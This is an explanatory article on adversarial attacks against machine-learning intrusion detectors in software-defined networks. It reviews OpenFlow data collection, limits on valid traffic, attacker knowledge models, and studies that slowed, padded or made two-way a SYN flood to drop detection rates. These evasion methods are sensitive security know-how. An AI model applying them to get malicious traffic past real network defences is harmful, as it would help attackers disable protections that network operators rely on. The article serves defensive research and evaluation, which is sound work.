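# Adversarial attacks on network intrusion detection systems in software-defined networks

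## How does a learned intrusion detector work inside a software-defined network?

A software-defined network (SDN) is a network whose switches take their forwarding rules from a central program, the controller. Operators often add a network intrusion detection system (NIDS), which watches traffic and flags attacks. Many of these detectors are now machine-learning models that learn from recorded traffic to label new traffic as benign or malicious. In an SDN, the controller can turn a malicious label into a blocking rule with no human involved. An attacker can try to avoid that rule by altering the traffic until the model labels it benign, which researchers call an adversarial attack. The attack's success depends heavily on how the network collects traffic data and what the detector does with them.

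### The controller and the flow table

A network's data plane forwards packets, and its control plane works out where they should go. In a traditional network, every router contains both planes. Each router runs its own routing protocol and exchanges messages with the others until they converge on a consistent view of the network (Di Gennaro, 2026, *Innovative Deep Learning Methods and a Benchmarking Dataset for Intrusion Detection Systems*). An SDN leaves the data plane in the switches and moves the control plane, largely or wholly, into the controller. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) defines the approach by this separation of planes "via standardized interfaces". The southbound interface connects the controller to the switches. A northbound interface lets other programs, such as an intrusion detector, query the controller and request changes.

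The usual southbound protocol is OpenFlow. Under the Open Networking Foundation's *OpenFlow Switch v1.5.1* (2014), a switch holds one or more flow tables. Each entry contains a description of the packets it matches, instructions for handling them, a priority, timeouts and counters. In this field, a flow is the set of packets that share the same source and destination addresses, ports and protocol. An entry can describe exactly one flow, or it can leave some fields open and cover many flows, in which case its counters record only their combined totals.

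When a packet arrives, the following happens:

1. The switch reads the packet's header and compares it with the entries in its first table. If several entries match, the one with the highest priority applies.
2. The switch updates the counters of the matching entry and carries out its instructions, for example to forward the packet through a certain port or to drop it.
3. If no ordinary entry matches, the packet falls to the table-miss entry, a catch-all with priority zero that the controller installs in advance. It commonly directs the packet to the controller. A table that lacks this entry drops unmatched packets by default.
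4. The switch passes the packet to the controller in a "packet-in" message.
5. The controller chooses a path. It sends one message that adds a new entry to the flow table and another, a "packet-out", that releases the waiting packet.
6. Later packets of the same flow match the new entry and no longer involve the controller. The switch deletes the entry after a set period without traffic (the idle timeout) or at the end of a fixed lifetime (the hard timeout).

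The controller receives the first packet of a new flow and, after that, little more than totals. The Open Networking Foundation lists only packets, bytes and duration as counters for a flow entry, and requires only the duration in seconds. Benlloch, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *MLDAS*, point out a resulting weakness: SDN detection mechanisms usually inspect only the first packet and apply the same decision to the rest, so an attacker can open with a normal packet and misbehave afterwards. Each new flow also takes the controller some work, so a flood of new flows can overload it.

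### From traffic to a blocking rule

A small experiment shows the whole path from traffic to response. Amaral, Moro and Malheiro (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, built a detection program that runs outside the controller. They tested it on a network that they emulated with Mininet, software that imitates switches and hosts on ordinary computers. One host launched a SYN flood, a mass of requests to open connections, against a web server. (A model file shown in the paper carries a date in September 2019, so at least part of the work seems to be several years older than the publication.)

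The switch exported flow records to the program every 60 seconds. The program merged records with the same source address, destination address and protocol. This step matters because a SYN flood that keeps changing its port numbers consists of thousands of tiny flows. The merged record covered 11,300 flows from 7,511 source ports to 113 destination ports, totaling 13,419 packets and 1,504,226 bytes over 21 seconds.

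The program used these totals to compute features, the numbers that a model takes as input. Dividing packets by duration gives 639 packets per second, dividing bytes by packets gives 112 bytes per packet, and dividing bytes by duration gives 71,630 bytes per second. These three values and the six totals make nine features.

The classifier was a k-nearest-neighbours model. It found the five labelled training records closest to each new record and classified it by a vote among them, with nearer records counting for more. Amaral and colleagues did not rescale the features, so the distance probably depended mostly on total bytes, which run into the millions, and hardly at all on bytes per packet. An attacker who knew this would know to change total bytes first.

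The model labelled the record as an attack. The program then sent a request to the open-source controller, Floodlight, which installed a blocking rule on the switch nearest the attacker. The flood ended 21 seconds after it began. That time depended partly on when the attack started. Exports were 60 seconds apart, so a flood that began just after one export could run for about a minute before the program received any record of it.

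Other detectors use far more features. *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (2026) describes CICFlowMeter, an open-source tool that computes 80 statistics per flow, as the de facto standard in research. Detectors do not always need that many. In *Intrusion detection in software defined network using deep learning approaches*, Ataa, Sanad and El-khoribi (2024) trained neural networks on InSDN, a public dataset recorded in 2020 on a virtual SDN testbed. Their best model with 48 features identified the type of attack with 99.02% accuracy. Another model, with only six features, reached 99.19% on the easier task of separating attacks from normal traffic. Neither model was tested on traffic altered to deceive it.

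### Where the detector sits

The detector can run as an application on the controller. Benlloch and colleagues did this with Ryu, a controller written in Python. Their program requests statistics from the switches, classifies each flow and, on detecting an attack, installs a high-priority rule that drops all traffic from the source address. This arrangement is simple but gives the detector little data. The paper describes its features as readily available from OpenFlow statistics, and they include the gaps between packets and the number of packets with particular TCP flags (markers that open, acknowledge or close a connection). The standard counters for a flow entry contain neither, so a detector that uses them needs copies of packets or some additional measurement. Blocking the source address also does not stop a machine that sends traffic from random false addresses, as several of the test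 attacks did.

A controller offers one kind of data that traffic records lack, the load on its own machine. Di Gennaro used such measurements to adjust a detector's alarm threshold as working conditions changed, to avoid false alarms during busy but legitimate periods.

A separate server that receives copies of packets can compute the full set of CICFlowMeter statistics, including the gaps between packets, without burdening the controller. It still relies on the controller to act on what it detects. *Safeguard* (2026) presents a design in which a device on the traffic path extracts features and passes them to a decision system, which asks a Floodlight controller to block suspicious source addresses. The test used fixed signatures, tuned to make errors as a learned model would, instead of a learned classifier, so it provides evidence about how the components work together but little evidence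 about machine learning.

Newer switches can run a small model themselves. *Programmable Data Planes for Network Security*, a survey by Singh, Acharya and Kwon (2025), reports that a model in the controller adds a delay of between 1 and more than 100 milliseconds, and sending traffic to a separate appliance adds between 1 and more than 10 milliseconds. Models inside a switch have identified flooding attacks in 400 to 500 nanoseconds. The switch handles every packet, so in principle it has the richest data, but its hardware limits what a model can compute. It has no native division, so even calculating an average packet size requires a workaround, and the model shares a few hundred megabytes of memory with ordinary forwarding. Decision trees suit these limits because they only compare numbers with thresholds. A very simplified neural network with layers of 64 and 32 units used up the capacity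 of one commercial switching chip.

Programmable network cards are a middle option. The detector in *FSNIC* (2026) keeps 34 bits of information from each packet, including its length, direction and TCP flags. It condenses the information from eight consecutive packets into a 77-bit input for the classifier.

The large speed differences cover communication and processing, but not the time a detector spends waiting for a flow to produce enough data. Amaral and colleagues received records once a minute, so moving the model into the switch would have saved them little time unless they had also changed what data it waited for.

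### What the model learns and how long it waits

A signature-based detector compares traffic with stored patterns of known attacks. *Network Threat Detection Using Machine/Deep Learning in SDN-Based Platforms* (Ahmed, Ngadi and colleagues, 2022) notes that such a detector recognises known attacks easily but cannot detect an attack for which no pattern exists. An anomaly-based detector flags departures from a model of normal behaviour. It can catch new attacks, but it raises false alarms when legitimate users do something unfamiliar.

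Papers on SDN security often use "anomaly-based" for any detector that learns, including supervised classifiers. The models of Amaral and colleagues and Benlloch and colleagues are of this supervised kind, trained on labelled benign and malicious traffic. Singh and colleagues warn that supervised models are weak against attacks unlike those in their training data. The detectors that Di Gennaro compared are closer to the strict meaning of "anomaly-based". They are autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress and rebuild their input, and they raise an alarm when they rebuild a stretch of traffic badly. An attacker can evade a supervised classifier with any traffic that falls on the benign side of its learned boundary, which may include traffic quite unlike anything a normal user sends. An autoencoder trained on normal traffic should be harder to evade this way, though this expectation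 needs testing.

Detectors also differ in how much of a flow they read. Statistics on a complete flow are informative, but they arrive only when the flow is over, and the damage may already be done. In *Early-Stage Anomaly Detection*, Pekar and Jozsa (2024) tested how well a detector works when it has to decide sooner, by cutting flows off after a fixed number of packets, from 2 to 20. Their detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They used one day of traffic from the public dataset CICIDS2017. That day had 502,350 flows, of which 175,987 belonged to denial-of-service attacks.

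When a model trained on complete flows classified the shortened ones, its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks that it catches) fell by up to 30%, and it needed about seven or eight packets to produce usable results. A model trained on equally short flows separated attacks from benign traffic fairly well from the second packet on, so much of the loss came from the mismatch between training and use. Waiting for more packets would not have solved the problem, since only 306 of the attack flows reached a twentieth packet. Pekar and Jozsa add that an attacker could imitate benign behaviour for the first few packets and begin the attack after the detector has decided.

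Some systems instead group packets into time windows of fixed length and classify each window once it ends, so a long flow may be split across several windows. The detector then produces decisions at regular intervals, and the timing of an attacker's packets affects which ones are classified together.

### Attacks on the model

Suppose *x* lists the features of some malicious traffic and *f* is the detector, so that *f*(*x*) = malicious. An adversarial example is a deliberately altered input *x*′ for which *f*(*x*′) = benign even though the traffic behind it is still malicious. For example, if the attacker in the SYN flood above spread the same packets over 42 seconds instead of 21, the duration would double, the packet rate would fall from 639 to about 320 per second, the byte rate would halve, and the other six features would stay the same. Whether the model would then label the record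 benign depends on which training records lie nearby. A slower flood also puts less strain on the server, and trade-offs like this limit much of what an attacker can do in practice.

An evasion attack alters traffic at detection time, after the model has finished training. A poisoning attack adds misleading examples to the training data so that the model learns the wrong boundary between benign and malicious traffic. Poisoning is a concern wherever a detector keeps learning from live traffic. Benlloch and colleagues, for instance, describe a controller that updates its trained model while it runs. An attacker whose traffic was labeled benign in those updates could gradually shift what the model accepts. Most research on SDN detectors, however, concerns evasion.

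Researchers also sort attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the detector's internals in full, which for the nearest-neighbours model would mean the training records, the nine features and the voting rule. A grey-box attacker knows some of this, perhaps the features but not the training records. A black-box attacker knows nothing of the internals and can at most send traffic and observe what happens to it. White-box results are useful as a worst case but are less informative about an outsider who has never seen the model.

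### Measuring detection and evasion

A confusion matrix counts the four possible outcomes of a test. Amaral and colleagues report one for the model that they chose, on 30 test records:

| | Labelled malicious | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious records (15) | 15 true positives | 0 false negatives |
| Benign records (15) | 1 false positive | 14 true negatives |

The detection rate, which is another name for recall, is the share of malicious records that the detector labels malicious:

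detection rate = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 15 / 15 = 100%

The false positive rate is the share of benign records that the detector labels malicious:

false positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives) = 1 / 15 ≈ 6.7%

Both figures are uncertain because there are so few records. A detector that catches only 82% of attacks in the long run would still catch 15 out of 15 about one time in twenty.

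A false positive rate of 6.7% also means many false alarms, even on a small network. Benlloch and colleagues recorded about 120,000 flows in seven hours on a small physical testbed, and roughly two thirds of them were legitimate. A detector with that false positive rate would raise more than 5,000 false alarms on the legitimate flows, and each alarm could cut off a user if the response is automatic.

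The evasion rate is the share of malicious records that the detector labels benign after an attacker alters them. If an attacker altered the 15 malicious records above and the detector labelled 12 of them benign, the evasion rate would be 12/15, or 80%, and the detection rate would fall from 100% to 20%. The false positive rate would stay at 6.7% because the benign records would not change. Accuracy, the share of all records labelled correctly, would fall from 97% to 57%.

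When malicious flows are rare, accuracy may barely drop even if an evasion attack succeeds. If they made up 1% of a test set, a perfect detector that began to miss all of them would still be 99% accurate. The evasion rate can also mislead, because it includes attacks that the detector would have missed unaltered. An evasion rate of 30% is alarming if the detector used to catch everything, but it means little if the detector already missed 28% of unaltered attacks.

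## What can an attacker know about the detector and change in the traffic?

An evasion rate depends heavily on which changes the researchers allowed. If an experiment lets the attacker set every feature to any value, the attacker can simply copy a record that the detector labels benign. Researchers therefore often write evasion as an optimisation problem with a condition on the result:

minimise ‖*d*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *f*(*x*) and *x* + *d* ∈ *C*

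As before, *x* lists the features of some malicious traffic and *f* is the detector. The change *d* lists the amount that the attacker adds to each feature, with zero for a feature left alone. The first condition requires the detector to give the altered record a different label, which means "benign" if the detector has two labels. The second requires the altered record to lie in *C*, the set of records that valid traffic can produce.

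The symbol ‖*d*‖ stands for the size of the change. It can mean the number of features changed, the largest change to any one feature, or the straight-line distance between the old record and the new one. In image research, the two distance measures approximate what a person would notice. Nobody looks at flow statistics that way, so Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, argue for counting changed features. They state the problem in almost the form above and add a budget, an upper limit on ‖*d*‖. Even a count of features only roughly measures how much the changes hamper the attacker, since changing one feature may leave the attack intact while changing another ruins it.

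### What counts as valid traffic

For images, *C* is hardly a restriction. In the general form of the problem that *NetDiffuser* (2026) gives, each rescaled feature only has to stay between 0 and 1. Network traffic has to meet several further conditions:

- It must follow protocol rules. A UDP flow, for example, cannot have TCP flags.
- Its values must be possible. Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, give the example of a packet's time-to-live field, which cannot exceed 255. Packet counts must also be whole numbers.
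- Its features must agree with each other. A minimum cannot exceed a mean, and byte totals must fit packet counts. *Robust Semi-Supervised Temporal Intrusion Detection for Adversarial Cloud Networks* (2026) describes an evaluation that discards altered records when they break rules like these.
- The attack must still work.

Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, illustrate the last two conditions with Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. In their example, the attacker sends a packet on each connection every 20 to 30 seconds, and the server closes any connection that goes more than 30 seconds without one. If an algorithm proposes three altered flows and the detector labels them all benign, a naive evasion rate would count three successes. The first flow has gaps of 22 to 28 seconds and is a working attack. The second has gaps of 18 to 32 seconds,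 which is valid traffic but harmless, because the server closes the connection before the late packet arrives. The third is impossible, because its minimum gap is 26 seconds and its maximum is 24.

A program can find the impossible flow from the record alone, but to find the harmless one it also needs the server's timeout, which is not among the features. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues instead keep each feature within the range recorded for that class of attack. This seems reasonable when the original packets are unavailable, but the combination of values can still make the attack fail even if each value is within its range.

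### A worked example

Take a flow of 1,000 packets and 60,000 bytes over 2 seconds. Its mean packet size is 60 bytes and its byte rate is 30,000 per second. Suppose the detector would label the flow benign if the mean were 100. The attacker could add 40 bytes of padding to each packet, or an experimenter could overwrite the mean in the record:

| Feature | Original | 40 bytes added to each packet | Only the mean edited |
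|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Duration (seconds) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total bytes | 60,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Mean packet size (bytes) | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Bytes per second | 30,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |

No traffic could produce the values in the last column, because 1,000 packets with a mean of 100 bytes contain 100,000 bytes, not 60,000. The defender could catch such a record by multiplying the packet count by the mean packet size and comparing the result with the byte count.

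Only three of these five features can vary independently, because the packet count, duration and total bytes determine the other two. An algorithm that treats all five as independent will therefore almost always produce a record outside *C*.

The attacker has other ways to reach a mean packet length of 100 bytes. Sending 600 packets of 100 bytes would leave the total bytes and the byte rate unchanged, but it would make the attack 40% weaker if the damage depends on the number of packets. Padding keeps the number of packets the same but uses two thirds more bandwidth, and it works only if the protocol and the target accept longer packets.

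### Feature space and traffic space

A feature-space attack edits the record. A traffic-space attack (many papers say "problem-space") changes packets, from which the detector's own software then computes the features. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises an influential framework by Pierazzi and colleagues that sets four conditions for traffic-space attacks: the attacker must have a means of making the change, the attack must still do what it was meant to do, the change must survive preprocessing, and the result must be plausible.

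A change to the traffic helps an attacker only if it survives the detector's preprocessing, which is easy to overlook. For example, varying the port numbers would have gained an attacker very little against Amaral and colleagues' program, because it merged flows with different port numbers.

The framework also covers side effects, the unintended changes that come with an intended one. In the table above, the attacker wanted a higher mean but also got a higher byte rate, which might cause the detector to classify the record as malicious again. Feature-space experiments can leave such effects out, which is one reason their success rates tend to be too high.

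Some features are also outside the attacker's control. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, assumes that attackers control what their own host sends and when, but not how the victim replies. Under this assumption, an attacker can change 42 of the 82 features in a corrected version of the CICIDS2017 dataset. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, divides 41 features in UNSW-NB15, another public dataset, into 15 that the attacker sets directly, 11 that the attacker can only influence, and 15 that depend on the other endpoint, the network or the monitoring system. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks* (2024) grades how easily an attacker can change each feature as high, medium or low. For example, it rates the longest gap between a client's packets as high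 and the destination address as low.

These classifications disagree on important features. Zaro treats the gaps between packets as changeable and TCP flags as fixed, while Li does the reverse. Alhussien and colleagues let the attacker change the number of bytes the destination sends back, but Li does not. Researchers can therefore test quite different attackers in two experiments and claim realistic limits for both.

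Freezing features can itself create impossible records. Li lets the attacker change the number of bytes sent but holds the sending rate fixed, which is consistent only if the duration changes in exact proportion to the bytes. Li acknowledges that the method does not enforce such dependencies, including the one between bytes and mean packet length. The paper's violation rate of 0% means only that the attack did not change the frozen features.

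### What the attacker knows

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) describe an attacker by five "powers" in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. Four concern what the attacker knows about the detector and can access: its training data, which the attacker may be able to read or write; its feature set; the trained model; and its outputs, which the attacker could use as feedback on trial inputs. The fifth is whether the attacker manipulates traffic or features.

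They consider an attack most realistic when the attacker changes real traffic, knows some of the features and has none of the other powers. Partial knowledge of the features is plausible because most detectors compute similar statistics, so an expert can guess many of them. Knowledge of the trained model is much less plausible because the model is stored on one of the best-protected machines in the network. They rate Aiken and Scott-Hayward's 2019 attack on SDN detectors as realistic by this standard. Most of the literature they reviewed is less realistic, and only a few papers manipulated traffic at all.

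Apruzzese and colleagues assume an attacker who already controls a machine inside the network. The table below extends their model to three attackers in an SDN. The entries for the outsider and the controller are inferences from how such networks operate, not their findings.

| Power | Compromised host | Outsider | Attacker in the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | None, unless the detector learns from live traffic | None, unless the detector learns from live traffic | Possibly, if the controller stores them |
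| Features | Some, by guessing | Some, by guessing | All, if the detector runs there |
| Trained model | None | None | Full, if the detector runs there |
| Feedback | Limited, through blocking | Limited and less reliable | Direct |
| Manipulation | Its own packets | Its own packets | Rules, counters and traffic paths |

An SDN differs from an ordinary network most in the feedback it can give an attacker. A conventional detector sends its alerts to an administrator, and the attacker learns nothing from them. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, automatic blocking is one of the few ways an attacker can observe the detector's decisions, provided the attacker knows that the detector caused the blocking. In an SDN that blocks automatically, a compromised host can learn the detector's decision by checking whether its packets still arrive.

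This feedback is slow, and the attacker can lose a host by seeking it. The program of Amaral and colleagues received records once a minute, so a single trial against it could take a minute, and a failed trial would cut the host off. Wu and colleagues (2019) attacked botnet detectors and evaded detection in almost 80% of cases after only dozens of queries. Apruzzese and colleagues, who discuss this attack, consider a few dozen queries unlikely to draw attention. That seems right where a person has to review the alerts, but much less so where the attacker loses a machine or an address with each detected query.

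An outsider learns less from getting no reply, because a firewall or congestion may have stopped the packets instead of the detector. But an outsider with many machines can lose some and continue. An outsider can also avoid queries by training a substitute model on public data and hoping that examples made to fool it will also fool the real detector, which is called transfer. If the target uses a commercial product, the attacker could buy a copy and experiment on it, though Apruzzese and colleagues expect this only of skilled and highly motivated attackers.

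An attacker who has taken over the controller has little use for adversarial examples, because they could delete the blocking rule instead. Apruzzese and colleagues exclude attackers who can modify the detector for a similar reason, which is that they have more direct ways to get what they want. The controller is also one of the few places from which someone could carry out a feature-space attack in practice. If a detector relies on counters that the controller passes on, the attacker can change those counters without altering any packets. Research on evasion is therefore mostly informative about attackers who have compromised a host or are outside the network.

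### Do validity rules make detectors harder to fool?

If most altered records are invalid, *C* might protect a detector even without a special defence. Work from Patrick McDaniel's group at Pennsylvania State University provides evidence both for and against this.

Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that restricting the attacker to feature values allowed with each protocol did not protect the detector. They counted a value as allowed if it occurred with the protocol in at least one training record. They trained neural networks on two network datasets, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, and on two image datasets for comparison. Their white-box attack changes one influential feature at a time. If a change conflicts with the record's protocol, the algorithm switches the protocol and sets to zero every feature that the new protocol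 does not allow. The attack succeeded on 99% to 100% of the network records it attempted, about as often as on images. In a typical NSL-KDD run, it changed about four features.

They then tested how many of NSL-KDD's 41 features an attacker needs to control by freezing random sets of them, producing more than 17 million adversarial examples in total. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled only about 12 features, and it was still just under 50% with five.

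There are several reasons to discount these numbers. The rules cover which values go with which protocol, but not arithmetic relations, such as the one between bytes and packet size. Switching a record from UDP to TCP satisfies the rules, but a real UDP flood cannot become a TCP connection and remain the same attack. One of the most common edits was to set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, because IRC records in NSL-KDD are mostly benign. The detectors were also weak before the attack, with accuracies of 77% and 75%. In one NSL-KDD run, the model had already labelled 39% of malicious records benign (2,532 of 6,416).

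Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with richer rules. Their program starts with all possible rules of a certain form and deletes each one that some real record breaks. It learned 5,330 rules from NSL-KDD, which they had cut to 11 features. They then ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard image attack that changes many features at once, and up to 82% of its examples broke the rules. They used a solver to try to repair these by changing up to a fifth of the features, but many of the repaired examples no longer fooled the model. The paper's headline figure, a 34% recovery in accuracy, comes from a dataset of phishing websites. Accuracy also rose on the network data, but the paper doesn't highlight by how much.

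The two papers' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. The 2021 paper also tested an attack that changes one feature at a time. After 10 steps, at most 10% of its examples broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all the rest. Both papers therefore suggest that validity rules seriously hinder attacks that change every feature but only slightly hinder those that change a few. The 2021 paper counted every example that the solver could not repair as a success for the detector, although a better search might have found a valid alternative.

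In 2024, Alhussien and colleagues tested a broader set of rules that fix some features, limit values to possible ranges, preserve dependencies between features, and keep each feature's mean and spread close to the original. They used a balanced sample of 35,628 flows from UNSW-NB15 and a second dataset, IoT-23, recorded from household and other connected devices. On UNSW-NB15, the rules cut the success rate of DeepFool, a white-box attack that searches for the smallest change needed to fool the model, from 99.99% to at most 0.001%. On IoT-23, where the aim was to pass attacks off as benign, DeepFool's success rate fell from 96.38% to 39.20%. The success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is also designed to make the model confident in the wrong label, fell from 99.30% to 42.20% on UNSW-NB15. The rules barely changed the success rate of ZOO, a black-box attack, but it was only about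 20% on that dataset without them.

DeepFool's collapse probably had more to do with the procedure than with the detector. Alhussien and colleagues applied the rules after DeepFool had generated its examples. DeepFool stops just across the decision boundary, so almost any later correction will push the record back. An attacker who searched for valid records from the start might do much better. Even after correction, about 19% of the DeepFool examples and 24% of the Carlini-Wagner examples were still invalid.

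For a closer comparison with Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, they enforced their own rules while running an attack that changes one feature at a time. The attack succeeded less often than under Sheatsley and colleagues' rules, which suggests that the stricter rules provide some protection. However, the resulting examples transferred better to some other types of model.

*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) ran seven standard attacks on NSL-KDD and discarded invalid examples instead of repairing them. Up to 80.3% of the examples were invalid. Counting only the valid ones reduced the severity of most attacks by between 52% and nearly 100%. This is good evidence that older evasion rates were inflated, but weaker evidence that detectors are safe, because none of the seven attacks was designed to produce valid traffic.

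Zaro's 2026 experiment comes closer to testing an attacker who searches within the limits. It tested two tree-based models and two neural networks, with detection thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate. Zaro attacked them with several methods, including one that tries values on either side of the thresholds inside each decision tree. The largest change in the main comparison roughly doubled a typical feature. Detection rates stayed between 90.9% and 99.7%, and an exact search for evasions of the tree-based models confirmed their scores. The test data favoured the detectors, because flows from the same attack session appeared in both training and testing. When Zaro tested on later traffic instead, the weakest model's detection rate under attack fell from 90.9% to 80.3%.

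These detectors were much harder to fool than those of Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, likely in part because they had better baseline accuracy and the attacker was more limited. Zaro capped the size of each change and ruled out changes to the protocol, whereas the earlier attack could change a few features by any amount.

A real attacker has no particular reason to keep ‖*d*‖ small, as long as the attack works. Zaro also retrained the detectors without one family of attacks, then tested them on that family. Average detection fell to 76% for the best model and 23% for the worst, so an attacker may gain more by switching to an unfamiliar attack than by slightly adjusting a familiar one.

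## How did an early SDN experiment cut detection from 100% to 0%?

Attackers can also make large changes to a familiar attack. In *Investigating Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems in SDNs*, Aiken and Scott-Hayward (2019) altered a common flooding attack in a few simple ways, and several classifiers' detection rates fell from 100% to 0%.

The experiment used two programs, Neptune and Hydra. Neptune is a detector for SDNs that can run several different classifiers. The paper describes it as anomaly-based, although its classifiers are supervised. Hydra tests Neptune by sending attack traffic through an emulated SDN and varying the properties of that traffic. Because Neptune computes its features from packets that crossed the emulated network, this is a traffic-space attack and cannot produce the impossible records that are common in feature-space experiments.

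### The SYN flood

To open a TCP connection, the client sends a SYN packet, the server replies and reserves memory for the half-open connection, and the client confirms. In a SYN flood, the attacker sends many SYN packets and never confirms. The server holds each reservation until it times out, and once it has no room for more half-open connections, it rejects connections from genuine clients.

Busy servers also receive many SYN packets from legitimate users. *Adaptive algorithms for identifying large flows in IP traffic* (2009), which proposes a way to detect SYN floods, describes the main difficulty as distinguishing a sudden abnormal burst from normal variation. An attacker can exploit this difficulty by making the burst look more like normal variation.

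The attacker cannot change some properties of the flood. *GADoT* (Abdelaty, Scott-Hayward and colleagues, 2022) points out that a SYN flood must consist of SYN packets, so features based on TCP flags have to stay the same. Altered packets also need valid headers, or the network will discard them.

### What Neptune learned from

Neptune's training data came from two unrelated public datasets. The benign traffic came from CICIDS2017 and the malicious traffic from a SYN flood in a DARPA dataset, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021).

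Ganesan and Sarac (2021), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks on Machine Learning based NIDS Systems in SDN*, reused both the data and Hydra, and they describe the set-up in more detail. After preprocessing, there were about 40,000 benign records and 32,000 malicious ones. Hydra emulated the network in Mininet with Faucet, an open-source controller. Each record had 12 usable features:

- packets and bytes, each counted in total, from the source and from the destination (six features)
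- packets per second, bytes per second and bytes per packet
- "pair flow" and "packet pair ratio", which appear to describe whether traffic also flows in the opposite direction, and in what proportion
- the IP protocol number

*Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence-Extended Reality (AI-XR) for Metaverses* (2022), a survey that cites the experiment, lists the dataset as KDD99. This is almost certainly a mistake, since Ganesan and Sarac worked with the data themselves and agree with Alatwi and Morisset. The survey's entry just above is for a study that did use KDD99, so the dataset may have been copied from the wrong row. The detector's name may also have caused confusion, because Gangadhar and Sterbenz (2017) trained a different SDN detector on KDD99 to recognise a "neptune" attack, that dataset's label for a SYN flood.

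In the datasets actually combined, all the benign records came from one network and all the malicious ones from another, recorded years apart. A classifier trained on them could score very well by learning how the two networks differed, for example in typical packet sizes, without learning much about floods. This could help explain why detection was perfect on the unaltered attack and collapsed after a few changes, although none of these papers tests the idea.

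### Three changes to the flood

Hydra altered packet rate, payload size and the volume of two-way traffic, according to Abdelaty and colleagues. They consider all three changes feasible in live traffic without compromising the attack. Each change removes a difference between a flood and ordinary use.

A flood usually sends packets much faster than a normal client. Slowing it down lowers both packets per second and bytes per second. This change hurts the attacker most, because the server can clear out old half-open connections while it waits for new ones. To make up for this, the attacker would need more machines, each sending slowly.

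SYN packets normally carry no data, so a flood consists of very small packets, whereas ordinary connections also include larger ones. Adding a payload raises bytes per packet and total bytes. This uses more of the attacker's bandwidth, but the server still has to reserve memory for each request.

Floods also tend to be one-sided. If the attacker uses false source addresses, the server's replies go elsewhere and the flow record shows packets in only one direction. Adding traffic in the other direction makes the record look more like a conversation and changes up to six of the 12 features (pair flow, packet pair ratio, the two destination counts and the two totals). It is less clear how easily a real attacker could do this. A genuine address would bring replies from the server but also give the controller an address to block.

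### Which changes fooled which classifiers

Aiken and Scott-Hayward tested four classifiers: k-nearest neighbours, a random forest, a logistic regression (which adds up the features with learned weights) and a support vector machine (which fits the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes). Ibitoye, Abou-Khamis and colleagues (2019), in *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks Against Machine Learning in Network Security*, report that the last three were generally vulnerable to the same changes and lost similar amounts of accuracy. Only one combination of changes substantially reduced k-nearest neighbours' detection rate, from 100% to 50%. The metaverse survey therefore overstates the result when it summarises all four classifiers as falling from 100% to 0%.

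Ganesan and Sarac reran the experiment with a neural network instead of k-nearest neighbours, and mixed the altered floods with benign traffic they had kept out of training. The table shows accuracy on this mixture for each combination, in per cent. The alteration they call "stealth" is probably all three changes at once.

| Alteration | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
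|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 100 |
| Rate | 43.7 | 43.2 | 41.0 | 45.1 |
| Two-way traffic | 28.6 | 53.0 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Rate and two-way traffic | 27.4 | 52.2 | 25.6 | 53.4 |
| Payload | 98.7 | 98.1 | 39.9 | 99.9 |
| Payload and rate | 98.6 | 98.1 | 40.9 | 100 |
| Payload and two-way traffic | 99.0 | 98.7 | 28.7 | 99.7 |
| "Stealth" | 99.1 | 98.7 | 27.3 | 99.7 |

These figures are accuracies, not detection rates, and the rate change shows how misleading accuracy can be. Ganesan and Sarac also trained random forests on fewer features, and those with 12, 10 and 9 features all scored exactly 45.097% on the rate-change test. The obvious explanation is that benign records made up 45.097% of the test and all three forests labelled everything benign. If so, their 45% accuracy corresponds to a detection rate of 0%, which matches the original result. The other three models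 scored slightly lower, so they probably caught few or none of the altered floods.

Two-way traffic lowered the random forest's score less than the support vector machine's. A forest with 11 features scored only 29% on this change, so benign records probably made up no more than about 29% of the test. If so, the full forest, which scored 54%, still caught roughly a third of the altered flood, as did the logistic regression.

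### More changes can mean less evasion

In the table's payload rows, padding evaded only the neural network. Surprisingly, when Ganesan and Sarac added padding to a flood that was already evading the other three models, those models detected it again. The random forest's accuracy, for instance, rose from 45.1% on the slower flood to 100% on the slower, padded one.

A likely reason is that the two changes have opposite effects on the same feature. Suppose a flood sends 1,000 packets per second of 60 bytes each, or 60,000 bytes per second. Halving the packet rate reduces this to 30,000, but doubling the packet size brings it back to 60,000.

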